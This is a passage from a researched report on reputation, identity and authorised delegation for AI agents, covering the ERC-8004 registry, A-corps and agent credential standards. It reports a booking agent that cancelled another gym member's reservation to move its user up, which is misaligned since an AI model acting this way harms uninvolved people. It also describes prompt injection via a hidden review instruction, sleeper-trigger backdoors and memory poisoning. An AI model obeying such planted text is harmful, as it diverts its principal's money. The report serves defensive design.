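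The sums at stake are also still small. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of the forged rating. The study doesn't show that anybody lost money because of a manipulated score. A seller hoping for a 1,000-dollar order would have a much stronger motive to buy a manipulated score.

### Leaving the filtering to applications

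The designers never meant buyers to rely on the plain average. In their draft, they warn that fake identities can inflate reputations, and they say the standard contributes by making ratings public in a common format. Applications can count only certain reviewers or tags, or calculate their own scores elsewhere. The designers also expected services to emerge that rate the reviewers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) defends blockchain records in a similar way, arguing that they let people audit particular claims but do not remove the need for trust.

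Filtering by tag doesn't make the numbers comparable. The 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum range from 3 to 100, with a median of 4. Some reviewers seem to have marked out of 5 and others out of 100, so the average of 36.5 is meaningless. On Base, most values above 100 are revenue figures. A buyer would need to know each reviewer's scale before averaging the ratings.

Filtering by reviewer works better, but it leaves few agents with ratings. If the repair firm excludes every reviewer the funding test flags, only about 6,000 agents on the three blockchains still have a rating, or 3.5% of those registered. The firm could instead count only reviewers it knows, but it could ask them directly without using the registry.

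The firm could also leave the work to a scoring service. QuickNode's *AgentX* page gives an agent a score with separate components for feedback, fake identities and reliability, and a service called Helixa scores agents from 0 to 100. The firm must then trust the service's formula. A good formula can discount forged ratings, but it can't make up for a lack of honest ones because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, such services still depend on the same ratings.

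### Faults of this registry and faults of cheap identities

Some of these problems come from choices that the designers could reverse. Early eBay had a fixed scale, counted each user only once in a seller's score, and accepted ratings only after a completed auction. ERC-8004 has none of these rules. A registry with all three would reject the rating of 390, keep revenue figures out of the average, and exclude reviewers who had never bought anything.

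Other problems would remain wherever wallets are free, because no formula that treats all wallets alike can tell real customers from well-made fakes. Suppose the registry capped scores at 100, counted each wallet once and used the median instead of the average. An attacker would then need forged ratings to make up about half of the total. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that means adding about 1,552 fakes, which would cost a little over $4 at Base's prices, plus the small expense of funding the wallets.

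Cheap ratings also make it easier for a cheater to return under a new name. Thirty perfect ratings on Base cost about 8 cents. In the earlier one-round example, cheating was profitable above a volume of 222 dollars. If buyers believed the purchased ratings and restarting cost nothing else, that threshold would fall to about 18 cents.

A cheat could also move to another blockchain, since each keeps separate ratings. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found no significant correlation between the two scores. Combining the records would help a buyer find past fraud, but it would also bring in forged praise from the blockchain where forging it is cheapest.

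### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes, which they have not built or tested:

- a standard check of whether an agent is active, with inactive ones hidden from searches
- a fixed unit and range for each tag
- a median or similar average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence
- ratings that must refer to a payment or task that others can verify
- a cost for rating that rises with the rating's influence
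- a default filter that treats wallets with the same funder as one party

A few projects already use parts of this. One modified version of the registry, Nuwa, limits ratings to between 0 and 100.

Some reviewers volunteered a proof of payment, and their ratings are the closest thing to a test of payment-backed ratings. On Base, 770 ratings claim such proof, and the funding test flags 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the claim is worthless because nobody verifies it, but their own data suggest that most of the payments were real. Of the 669 ratings that cite an x402 payment number, 668 lead to a payment into the same marketplace's escrow account.

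One possible explanation is that sellers bought from themselves and got their money back minus the fees. Another is that the customers were genuine and shared a funder for an innocent reason, such as a platform giving them their first coins. The published figures aren't enough to tell which is right. They do show that a simple rule requiring payment to the agent's registered wallet would reject nearly all of these ratings, honest or not, because the money went to the escrow account first.

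Even with a perfect check of payments, faking sales would cost only the marketplace's fees. At a 5% fee, a wholesaler could fake 1,000 dollars of sales for 50 dollars. Weighting each rating by the amount paid would help, because a record of large sales would then cost more to fake than one of many tiny sales. Xiong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers deposit money and lose it if somebody successfully disputes their rating, but a person or body would have to decide the dispute.

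The filter based on funders has been tested only on past data, from a period when reviewers had little reason to hide where their coins came from. Once such a filter affected scores, an attacker could fund each wallet through a different route. The study did not test validation because the researchers saw no validation registry on the main networks during their observation period. A draft companion standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, would define five kinds of verification and give buyers a common risk score from 0 to 100, though someone would still have to carry out the checks honestly.

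*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) addresses a different weakness: an agent's record in one kind of work may reveal little about its ability in another. It proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Each entry notes how rigorously the work was checked, so that an expert's review counts for more than an automated test. A set of rules then determines, based on the card, whether the agent gets a job, what data it may see and how much money it must deposit.

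In their invented example, a client needs a security audit of a smart contract that holds 10 million dollars. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and ten security jobs checked by automated scanners. A second has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent, but the cards favour the second because debugging work doesn't count towards a security job.

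Chishti and colleagues present this as a conceptual framework, without a working system or an experiment. They acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of how strong a check is, that agents and verifiers could collude, and that new agents would struggle to get started. Separate cards would make that last problem worse. The average rated agent on Ethereum has two ratings in total, so dividing them by type of work would leave most cards empty.

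## What a record attaches to when an agent can be copied or reconfigured

In the ERC-8004 registry, ratings are attached to an agent's token number. If the wholesaler gives its sales agent a different model, the agent keeps its number and its ratings. An agent's *configuration* is the model, instructions, tools and memory that together determine how it behaves. The operator can change any of these without telling anyone, so a buyer who looks up 500 good ratings may be reading about a configuration that no longer exists.

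Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents that can be copied or reconfigured. If they are right, improving rating systems for these agents is a waste of effort. If their conclusion is only partly right, ratings could still help, but the record may need to belong to something other than the agent, such as the business that runs it.

### Why reputation needs a lasting subject

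A reputation helps a buyer predict how a seller will behave and gives the seller a reason to behave well. The eight preconditions that Hu and colleagues list fall into three groups. Prediction requires that the same party stay behind the name, act much as it did before, and deal repeatedly. A record can exist only if others can observe the party's conduct and both sides remember it. Deterrence requires that losing a good name hurt the party, that others learn from seeing it happen, and that a new name be hard to get.

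People meet most of these conditions without trying. Agents built on language models have four features that get in the way.

An AI agent combines a model with code that organises its work, a memory store, instructions, tools and the context of the current task, and its operator can replace each of these separately. Most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so they differ mainly in the other parts. A team of agents running on different models can also operate under a single name.

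An agent's persona can change too. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a persona to a model made its output up to six times as toxic. A persona can also drift even if nobody changes the instructions. In another study, therapy-style and philosophical conversations sped up this drift about sevenfold.

An agent's memory of earlier deals is usually text stored separately from its model, and the operator can edit or delete it. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, stay fixed while the agent works. Outsiders may also be able to tamper with the stored memory. One attack planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate just by sending queries. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which the operator adds a note to an agent's context about its punishment for past misconduct. The agent may express regret and promise to reform,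 but it loses that lesson when the operator clears the context.

An operator can run thousands of identical instances of an agent and replace any of them in seconds. Shutting down the instance that cheated achieves little if the operator starts another with the same configuration a moment later.

The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have considered holding each identity responsible for its own acts, treating the identities as symptoms, or holding the whole person responsible whichever identity acted. Hu and colleagues report that courts have never settled on one approach, and they expect agents to be an even harder case because agents don't share a body. But the comparison also suggests that an operator could take the body's place and answer for every configuration it runs.

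### Three ways a good record comes apart from conduct

Sometimes an agent's configuration changes while its name stays the same. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has made 1,200 sales in four months and its operator updates the model every month. Just after an update, the new configuration has made none of those sales. The change need not be dishonest, since providers routinely update their models. But a dishonest operator could use a careful configuration to collect good ratings and then switch to one that lies about stock.

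Whitewashing does the opposite. The operator abandons a name with a bad record and runs the same configuration under a new name, so the agent behaves as before but no longer carries its record.

Somebody may also clone a trusted agent. The copier doesn't need the original files, because researchers have shown that questioning a model through its public interface is enough to reproduce its behaviour. The clone negotiates just like the agent that buyers already know, so they may trust it, and its new operator can then modify it. This threat seems weaker than the other two, because the ratings stay with the original agent and a buyer who checks the name will notice the difference. A harder case is an operator that runs fifty copies under one name. If one of them cheats because of something in its own memory, it is unclear whether the other forty-nine deserve the bad rating.

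Businesses did all of this before there were agents. A restaurant can change its chef, a builder can close one company and open another, and a counterfeiter can copy a brand. Agents make it faster, cheaper and harder to see. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that builds a record by making many small, honest deals within hours, then uses that record to commit one big fraud. A human trader might need months to do the same.

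### Is reputation really inapplicable?

A wholesaler can replace its entire sales staff and keep its reputation. Hu and colleagues argue that a company's reputation ultimately rests on human beings, because shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. But if a company can have a reputation because the people behind it bear the loss, then an agent's conduct can count towards the reputation of whoever runs it.

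An operator's record also helps with prediction. Suppose the wholesaler has changed its agent's configuration twenty times, and sales went smoothly after each change. The repair firm knows nothing about the next configuration, but it has some evidence that this operator tests its agents before using them with customers.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to fail in two stages. First, as agents pass tasks to other agents, the person at the top becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for something they barely understood or controlled. Later, there may be no principal, for example when an agent starts other agents, when someone abandons an agent that keeps running, or when an agent earns enough to pay for its own computing.

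They think the web is moving in this direction and point to agents on blockchains that control their own wallets, but they don't estimate how common such agents are. A buyer can also refuse to deal with an agent that has no principal. If the repair firm refuses, it loses one cheap offer, and the agent gains nothing from being impossible to punish. Refusing doesn't protect people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as the owner of a website it breaks into, but a reputation score wouldn't protect them either.

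Marketplace reviews are another counterexample. Hu and colleagues reply that manufacturers are liable for defects and that the goods don't change after the review. They answer the objection that human identity is also fluid by saying that nobody can copy a person, run the copies in parallel or reset a person to an earlier state. Both replies are fair about the agent itself, but a company that sells an agent's services can be as liable and as lasting as a manufacturer.

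They think better training won't remove the problem. A safer model may keep its persona more reliably, but an operator can still swap its parts, wipe its memory or copy it. Models that go on learning after release might remember a punishment, but their behaviour would keep changing, so old ratings would predict it less well.

The argument from fixed weights is weaker than it seems, though, because an agent can react to a sanction that it reads about in its context. In the simulated market with a governance graph, agents colluded less when they received notices of fines, although their weights never changed. But an agent can't ensure that this information stays in its context, so the operator needs a reason to keep it there.

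### Attaching the record to a version

The last objection is that buyers could check an agent's configuration instead of trusting its name. Hu and colleagues themselves favour this approach, which they call *configuration binding*. A cryptographic proof ties the agent's identity to its current model, instructions, tools and memory, if possible without revealing them. Any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation.

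It is hard to decide what counts as a change. An agent's memory changes with every customer, so if that counts, no record can grow beyond one deal. If only a change of model counts, an operator can instruct the same model to lie and keep the agent's ratings. Hu and colleagues list this "granularity problem" among their open questions. It is odd that their alternative depends partly on a full reset after any change, since they say earlier in the paper that an identity can't realistically reflect every change in real time.

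A less drastic approach is to keep the old ratings but label them by version. The buyer might see 1,188 ratings for earlier configurations and 12 for the present one. The buyer would then give little weight to a spelling correction in the instructions and a lot to a new model. Hadfield and colleagues want identification systems to track an agent's genealogy as it splits, multiplies or merges, whether it lasts twenty milliseconds or twenty years. They also propose an "agent bill of materials" that lists the underlying models, their evaluations and the provider. Someone would have to verify these entries, which would otherwise be just another of the seller's descriptions of itself.

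Even when an agent's name matches its configuration exactly, the agent may still behave badly. A malicious message can hijack a well-rated agent mid-task. Researchers have also trained models to behave well until a specific trigger appears, and this conditional behaviour survived safety training. If the trigger never appeared while an agent was building its record, a buyer can't use that record to predict how the agent will act when it does.

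Hu and colleagues therefore want to rely on real-time monitoring and automatic intervention, so that a system outside the agent stops any action that breaks the declared rules. A marketplace could do this for trades on its own site, but the repair firm can't do it for an agent on the wholesaler's computers. False promises about pumps also may not break any rule that a program can check. Hu and colleagues present the idea as a change of perspective, not a finished design.

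The argument works against the common practice of attaching a score to an agent's name without checking the agent's configuration or knowing who will lose if the score falls. It doesn't rule out reputation where a lasting operator is accountable for the agent. Most of the commercial agents that a repair firm would meet today probably have such an operator, though the buyer may not be able to tell who it is.

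### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, a law paper by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, is the most ambitious attempt to give agents themselves a lasting identity. It opens with a story set in 2030. Your AI assistant offers to speed up your internet connection, and you accept. It creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to your door because your home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to having run one of the agents listed in the log.

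*Thin identity* ties an agent's act to a human principal, so investigators can ask whether a person did something wrong. *Thick identity* picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit that can be sanctioned. It involves sorting the copies and helpers into units that each have stable goals.

Arbel and colleagues give two reasons why holding people liable isn't enough. A principal may be abroad, dead, out of money or impossible to find. More fundamentally, a principal often can't prevent the harm. They compare an agent to a shop employee who attacks somebody for reasons of his own. The employer may have had no way of knowing, but the employee knew his own plans and could have chosen not to attack, so the law punishes him too. An agent likewise makes decisions that nobody has reviewed, in pursuit of goals that training and instructions only partly determine, and checking each decision would defeat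 the purpose of using an agent.

The law has to identify the right agent to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. An outsider usually can't tell which case applies to a swarm of copies.

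The case against relying on human liability is weaker than the employee example suggests. A business that must pay for all the harm its agent does, however careful it was, has a reason to give the agent a smaller budget, choose a safer agent or do the job another way, even if it can't foresee each decision. But this works only up to the amount the business can pay, so the practical reason still applies to harm beyond that amount.

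### A company that agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the *A-corp* (algorithmic corporation), which humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The owners' names are on record, which provides thin identity.

One agent, the manager, starts with a secret digital key to the company. It can issue more limited credentials to other agents, so one copy might be allowed only to inspect the network settings and another to spend up to 100 dollars. Anything an agent does with a valid credential is legally the company's act. The company can't argue that an agent exceeded its instructions, because the law doesn't recognise the agent.

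Thick identity is supposed to follow from control of property. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, whatever they are. If a company managed by an agent cheats, a court can take some of both, so the agent has a reason to avoid fraud and to share control only with agents whose goals match its own.

Suppose the manager's task is to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy of the same model has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the copy look up the price of a car to the airport but wouldn't give it access to the ticket budget. Managers will make mistakes, but Arbel and colleagues expect companies whose agents work against each other to waste their money and fail. The surviving companies would act like a single agent with consistent goals, and outsiders wouldn't need to know how many agents each one contained.

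This is a prediction about companies that don't exist yet. The evidence offered that models respond to legal incentives is an interactive simulation that sceptics can try. It is less certain that a model would guard its key or judge another agent's goals well. Goals can also be consistent without being honest, so if courts rarely catch fraud, some of the survivors could be well organised and dishonest.

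The property also ultimately belongs to the human owners. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner whose aims differ from the agent's might take all the money out and close the company. They suggest that owners of successful companies might let their agents spend some of the money on the agents' own goals, as a kind of salary. Otherwise, a fine mostly costs the owner money, much as it would in an ordinary company.

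Limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues prefer as the default, creates another gap. Suppose an A-corp with 300 dollars takes 1,000 dollars for pumps that don't exist, and its owner withdraws the 1,000 at once. A court could seize only the remaining 300 dollars, which is less than the extra 800 dollars that cheating brought in compared with an honest sale. The court would have to collect from the owner as well. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can already do this when an owner has put in too little money, mixed company funds with personal ones or used the company for fraud, and they want courts to apply these rules aggressively.

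An owner could also set up one company after another. Arbel and colleagues mention this problem only briefly, noting that each company costs something to register and fund. That expense adds to the cost of starting again under a new name. In the earlier one-round example, raising the cost of restarting from 100 to 500 dollars would raise the volume at which cheating pays from 222 to about 1,111 dollars, which would barely protect a buyer of forty pumps.

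### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues argue that agents don't need to fear punishment or want anything for fines to affect them. An agent only has to act in ways that tend to bring about some result and change its actions when a fine makes that result harder to reach. The fines in the simulated market partly support this, since they reduced collusion without ending it.

A more serious worry is that an agent might behave well only until it is powerful enough to do what it likes, and an A-corp would help it get rich in the meantime. One reply is that a company's wealth is at least visible and within reach of the courts. An agent that can prosper legally also gains less by breaking the law, and other A-corps that depend on trade would have a reason to help stop it. None of this would help much against a single act so harmful that no later penalty could make up for it.

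If A-corps do well, AI agents might end up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and people would still have the vote.

Hadfield and colleagues doubt that accountability requires a new legal person, because existing law on injuries, property and companies can already hold someone responsible for what an agent does. They add that people might use the new entity to shift liability away from themselves. Hu and colleagues are more sympathetic to the idea. In their view, reputation can't make the agent a stable subject, but the law can use the A-corp to create one at the level of the operator.

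### The bills in Argentina and Delaware

Two governments have proposed something similar. On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to declare in its charter that it is automated, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay from its own assets for harm its agents cause. Congress was still considering the bill in late August, according to Hadfield and colleagues.

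Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support the idea behind the Argentine bill but not its details. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they point out that the bill has no register, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim may be unable to find out which company's agent did the damage. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to the whole approach, warning that it would give AI a master key to our financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that agents are entering those systems anyway and that registered companies are easier to control than anonymous agents, though by their own account the bill lacks the provisions that would make this true.

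Delaware, the leading US state for incorporating companies, announced a draft law in July 2026 for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC. As WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* explains, each AIC would have a single member, a person or an organisation, who must keep it adequately funded. An AI agent would run the company and keep a log of its activities. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if they failed to fund it adequately or used it to commit fraud or break the law.

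The draft would allow only a supervised trial. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that a committee of state officials would decide which companies may take part. Each company would need minimum capital and would have to tell counterparties that they are dealing with an autonomous entity. The programme would run for 30 months, with most individual tests limited to 24. Banking would be excluded. Officials could suspend a company, revoke its status or ask a court to dissolve it, according to Arab48's *ولاية ديلاوير الأميركيّة تدرس الاعتراف بشركات يديرها الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The draft is pending until the state legislature returns in January 2027.

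Critics have focused on who pays when something goes wrong. The law professor Christopher Bruner told WHYY that there is no overall plan for dealing with the consequences. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the new companies could protect powerful AI firms and their investors. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, says the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

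The Delaware draft offers more than the Argentine bill to a buyer like the repair firm, which would at least know that the seller had some capital and that a log existed. But the member can be another company. Unless officials also record who is behind that company, a victim could trace the agent to its member and still not find a person.

### Agent, operator or developer

A record could attach to an agent in a particular configuration, to its operator, or to the developer of its model. The choice would affect what a buyer could learn from the record and who would be hurt by bad ratings.

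| Record belongs to | What it helps predict | Whom a sanction reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, in one configuration | How that configuration behaves in similar deals | Nobody who minds, unless the operator loses business too |
| Operator | How well it chooses, limits and corrects its agents | The party that can change or stop the agent |
| Developer | Faults common to agents built on its model | The company that can retrain the model, and also its honest customers |

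The agent's own record is the most specific, but it starts again with each important change, so it may be too short to mean much. Suppose the wholesaler's present configuration has made 12 sales without a complaint. A configuration that cheated in one sale out of twenty would still get through 12 sales without cheating 54% of the time, and one that cheated in one out of five would do so 7% of the time. The 1,188 older sales help only if the buyer knows that the same operator was responsible for them.

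A record attached to the operator lasts longer than one attached to the agent, and it gives the party that can fix the agent a reason to do so. A wholesaler that loses customers because its agent was dishonest can correct the agent's instructions, go back to the earlier model or shut the agent down. The record is less useful if the operator runs many different agents, because a company with an excellent booking agent may have a terrible sales agent. It also fails if the operator can easily hide its identity or start again as a new company.

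Buyers could learn from a developer's record about a weakness that affects many sellers at once, such as a model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in web pages. But the record can hardly help the repair firm choose between two wholesalers whose agents use the same model. Boycotting the developer would also punish sellers who had done nothing wrong, and because most of the indexed agents use one of three model families, buyers might have few sellers left.

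For the pump sale, the best arrangement would be a record in the operator's name, with separate results for each agent and version. The buyer could then predict an agent's behaviour from its version's results, and a bad rating would harm the operator. If the wholesaler rents its agent from a service provider, the provider is the operator. The provider should answer for a discount the agent invents, but the wholesaler should answer for pumps it never ships. With a single score under either name, buyers would blame one company for the other's failure.

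## Proving who sent an agent and what it is allowed to do

A record in the operator's name helps a buyer only if the buyer can tell that an agent belongs to that operator. The buyer also needs to know what the agent may agree to. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose *authenticated delegation*, which lets an outsider verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. They would build it on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one app limited access to their data in another, and OpenID Connect, which lets a website rely on another company's login.

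### Signatures and tokens

A *digital signature* depends on a pair of matching numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes an order from 40 pumps to 400, the check fails. But a signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the message, so the signer's identity has to be established some other way.

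An *access token* is a piece of data that a program presents to a service to gain access. In OAuth, a person signs in, reviews the access the program is requesting and approves it. A server then issues a token that covers only that access, usually for a limited time, and the program never receives the person's password. Anybody who holds the simplest kind of token can use it. A stricter kind works only together with the program's private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

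### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the repair firm sends its agent to order the forty pumps, and the wholesaler wants to know whether the firm will honor the order.

1. The firm's owner signs in to a service that manages the firm's accounts and grants a permission: one order, up to 40 pumps, at most 1,000 dollars, until six o'clock on Friday.
2. The service writes these terms into a credential, adds identifiers for the firm and the agent, and signs it.
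3. The agent sends its order with the credential attached. It signs the order with its own key, which proves that it is the agent named in the credential.
4. The wholesaler's system checks both signatures, compares the order with the permission, looks at the expiry time and checks with the issuing service that the firm hasn't cancelled.
5. If everything is in order, the wholesaler accepts and returns a signed receipt. Both businesses keep the order, the credential and the receipt in their logs.

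The main improvement over current practice is that the wholesaler learns the agent's limits. A firm can already write "spend no more than 1,000 dollars" in its agent's instructions, but the agent may ignore this and the wholesaler never sees it. South and colleagues describe a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every patient record, including a video that the agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the credential had specified that the agent reads only text, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

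Both sides can run the same checks. The repair firm's agent can ask the seller's agent for a credential and see whether it covers selling pumps at 25 dollars each. South and colleagues want this mutual check whenever agents deal with each other. Without it, in their example, someone could pose as a hospital and send an insurer false claims, or the insurer could reject genuine claims because it can't be sure who sent them.

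Each check catches a particular fault and misses others.

| Check | What it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A forged or altered credential | A credential issued to the wrong person |
| Scope | An order for 50 pumps | A bad purchase within the limits |
| Expiry | Last month's permission | Misuse before Friday evening |
| Revocation | A permission the firm has cancelled | An order placed just before the firm cancelled |

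If sellers contact the issuer before every sale, a cancelled permission stops working at once, but the issuer sees everything the firm buys and no one can trade while its server is down. The issuer could instead grant permissions that last ten minutes and renew them automatically. Sellers then don't need to contact the issuer, but a cancelled permission may keep working for up to ten minutes.

The agent could also exceed its spending limit by presenting the same credential to five wholesalers. Each would see a valid order for 1,000 dollars, and the firm would owe 5,000. To prevent this, either the issuer or whoever releases the money has to keep a running total. The mandates that payment networks are developing take the second approach.

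Permissions also have to be precise before anyone can check them. The owner probably thinks in terms such as "get us some decent pumps, but don't do anything silly", and no wholesaler can test an order against that. South and colleagues outline a way to turn permissions in ordinary language into precise rules that others can audit. The owner would still have to read the rules, because if the translation dropped "don't pay strangers in advance", the resulting credential would be valid and would let the agent make such payments.

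### Standards, drafts and products in late 2026

Most of the parts for these five steps exist. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published OAuth 2.0 in 2012 and a standard for signing individual web requests in 2024. In its 2025 white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, found such standards adequate for agents in simple cases inside one organisation's systems but saw gaps where agents cross from one organisation to another, as in the pump sale.

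Several groups are working on those gaps. In 2025 an IETF group called Web Bot Auth began adapting the standard for signed requests for use by bots and agents, so that a site can verify which operator sent a visitor. Another group works on *workload identity*, which means identifying a running program rather than the person using it. Participants at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco also held an exploratory session, called AUDIT, on tracing what agents do with the authority people give them. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that much of the discussion there covered old problems, which agents now make faster and larger.

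In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents. NIST uses concept papers to seek comments on possible projects, and they set no rules.

Know Your Agent Operating System, or KYA-OS, is closer to a complete design. The identity-checking company Vouched donated it in March 2026 to an industry group, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which announced the present name in *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). It has three levels. The lowest relies on existing logins, the middle adds credentials for delegation and a way to revoke them, and the highest adds audit records that nobody can alter. A product that supports only the lowest level could therefore give a seller no way to verify what the principal allowed. The foundation reports early demonstrations in which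 agents bought things for consumers, but a task force was still refining the specification at the time of the announcement.

| Work | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | Limited access to an account; shared logins | Adopted standards in everyday use |
| Signed web requests | Proof that a request came from a key's holder | Published standard; some cloud agents sign |
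| Web Bot Auth and workload identity | Identifying an operator's agent or a running program | In development at the IETF |
| AUDIT | Tracing delegated authority | Exploratory session |
| NIST's agent identity work | Applying existing standards to agents | Concept paper |
| KYA-OS | Identity, delegation and revocation together | Specification in development |

Even a finished standard is of little use until others adopt it. Chan and colleagues point out that identifiers for agents help only if counterparties recognise them. If the wholesaler's system can't read the repair firm's credential, the wholesaler still can't tell who sent the agent.

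### When an agent passes the job on

Suppose the purchasing agent hires another company's freight agent to arrange delivery. The purchasing agent can issue it a second, narrower credential that covers one shipment at no more than 80 dollars. A carrier that receives this credential can follow the signatures back to the repair firm and check that no agent in the chain granted more authority than it had. This is safer than handing over the purchasing agent's own credential, which would let the freight agent buy pumps too, and the wholesaler's log would attribute those purchases to the purchasing agent.

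An OAuth extension from 2020 already standardizes part of this. It lets a token record that one program is acting for another, along with any programs earlier in the chain. But when a service decides whether to grant access, the rules allow it to consider only the party being represented and the program now making the request, not the earlier programs, which are listed for information.

Permission also becomes harder to cancel. If the firm withdraws it on Wednesday, the freight agent's credential may keep working until Friday unless the issuer has made the credential depend on that permission.

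The identifier in the credential can also be ambiguous. Flanagan describes a discussion between two of the IETF groups about how loosely OAuth has distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. When an agent starts ten copies of itself, an identifier for the software can't show which copy placed the order.

A fuller chain also reveals more about the principal. Flanagan imagines someone whose agent must find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without their current employer finding out. The airline doesn't need most of that information. It may not need a name either, since a service can verify that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. But if several services use the same identifier, they could piece together the person's life. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials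 for work and private life to make this harder.

### When an agent believes what it reads

Language models take in instructions and information as the same kind of text, so an agent can mistake a line on a web page for an order from its principal. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a product review containing a hidden instruction for AI agents to buy from a different shop. The agent goes there and presents its credential. The signature is genuine, the order is for 40 pumps at 1,000 dollars, and Friday is two days away, so all the checks succeed and the firm's money goes to a fraudster.

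A limit on which sellers the agent may use protects the firm only if someone other than the seller enforces it before the money moves. In the five steps above, the seller compares the order with the permission. Even if the owner had named the wholesaler as the only permitted seller, a fraudulent seller would have had no reason to turn the order down. South and colleagues use a similar outside check in their example of an agent that books flights. The user stores a card with the booking service instead of pasting its number into the agent's instructions, and the service enforces a spending limit no matter how badly the agent has been misled.

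An agent can also do harm when nobody has deceived it. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI oversight software, describes in its August newsletter how an Australian man asked his agent to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system let any member cancel another member's reservation, tried this on the person at the top of the list, and moved its user up. It couldn't undo the cancellation. The man was allowed to use the gym's system, so a credential naming him would have been valid. The gym needed to check whether he was allowed to cancel that particular booking.

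### When the service can't tell that an agent is there

Everything so far applies to agents that present a credential, but many don't. Some work in the user's own browser or phone, where the user is already logged in, so the service receives the same account details and device signals as it would from the user.

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for the heads of public services and established businesses, treats who sent an agent and what it is allowed to do as the central uncertainty. Software that looks for robotic behaviour may sometimes indicate that a program is clicking, but it can't establish what the customer allowed the program to do. Loosemore advises organisations to plan for two situations. If an agent arrives with evidence of who runs it and what its user permitted, the service should check the evidence and keep a record. If it has no such evidence, the service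 should control the action instead, with a cap on spending, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. He also wants the service's own limits to apply to agents that do present evidence, because a hijacked agent won't stay within what its user permitted.

The parts wholesaler could let any logged-in customer order up to 500 dollars of parts a day, ask the account holder to approve anything larger, send a receipt for each order and wait an hour before packing, all without knowing whether a human is placing the order. These measures would also help against a human thief with a stolen password. They don't depend on everyone else adopting them, which Chan and colleagues count as an advantage of tools for intervening in or reversing an agent's actions.

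Each measure has its own weakness. A confirmation is worthless if the agent can give it itself, so the request shouldn't appear in a browser window the agent controls, or arrive by email if the agent reads the user's mail. Someone who has to approve thirty orders a day will soon approve them without looking. Some actions can't be undone. For example, the class may be over by the time the displaced gym member complains.

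Caps and credentials also don't limit how many legitimate requests arrive. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The owners were entitled to object, and proof that they had authorised the filings would not have reduced the number of objections. He thinks early payment schemes show that signed instructions and tight limits can work together, but he doesn't know whether the same approach will suit benefits, health or housing.

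### Amazon's attempt to keep shopping agents out

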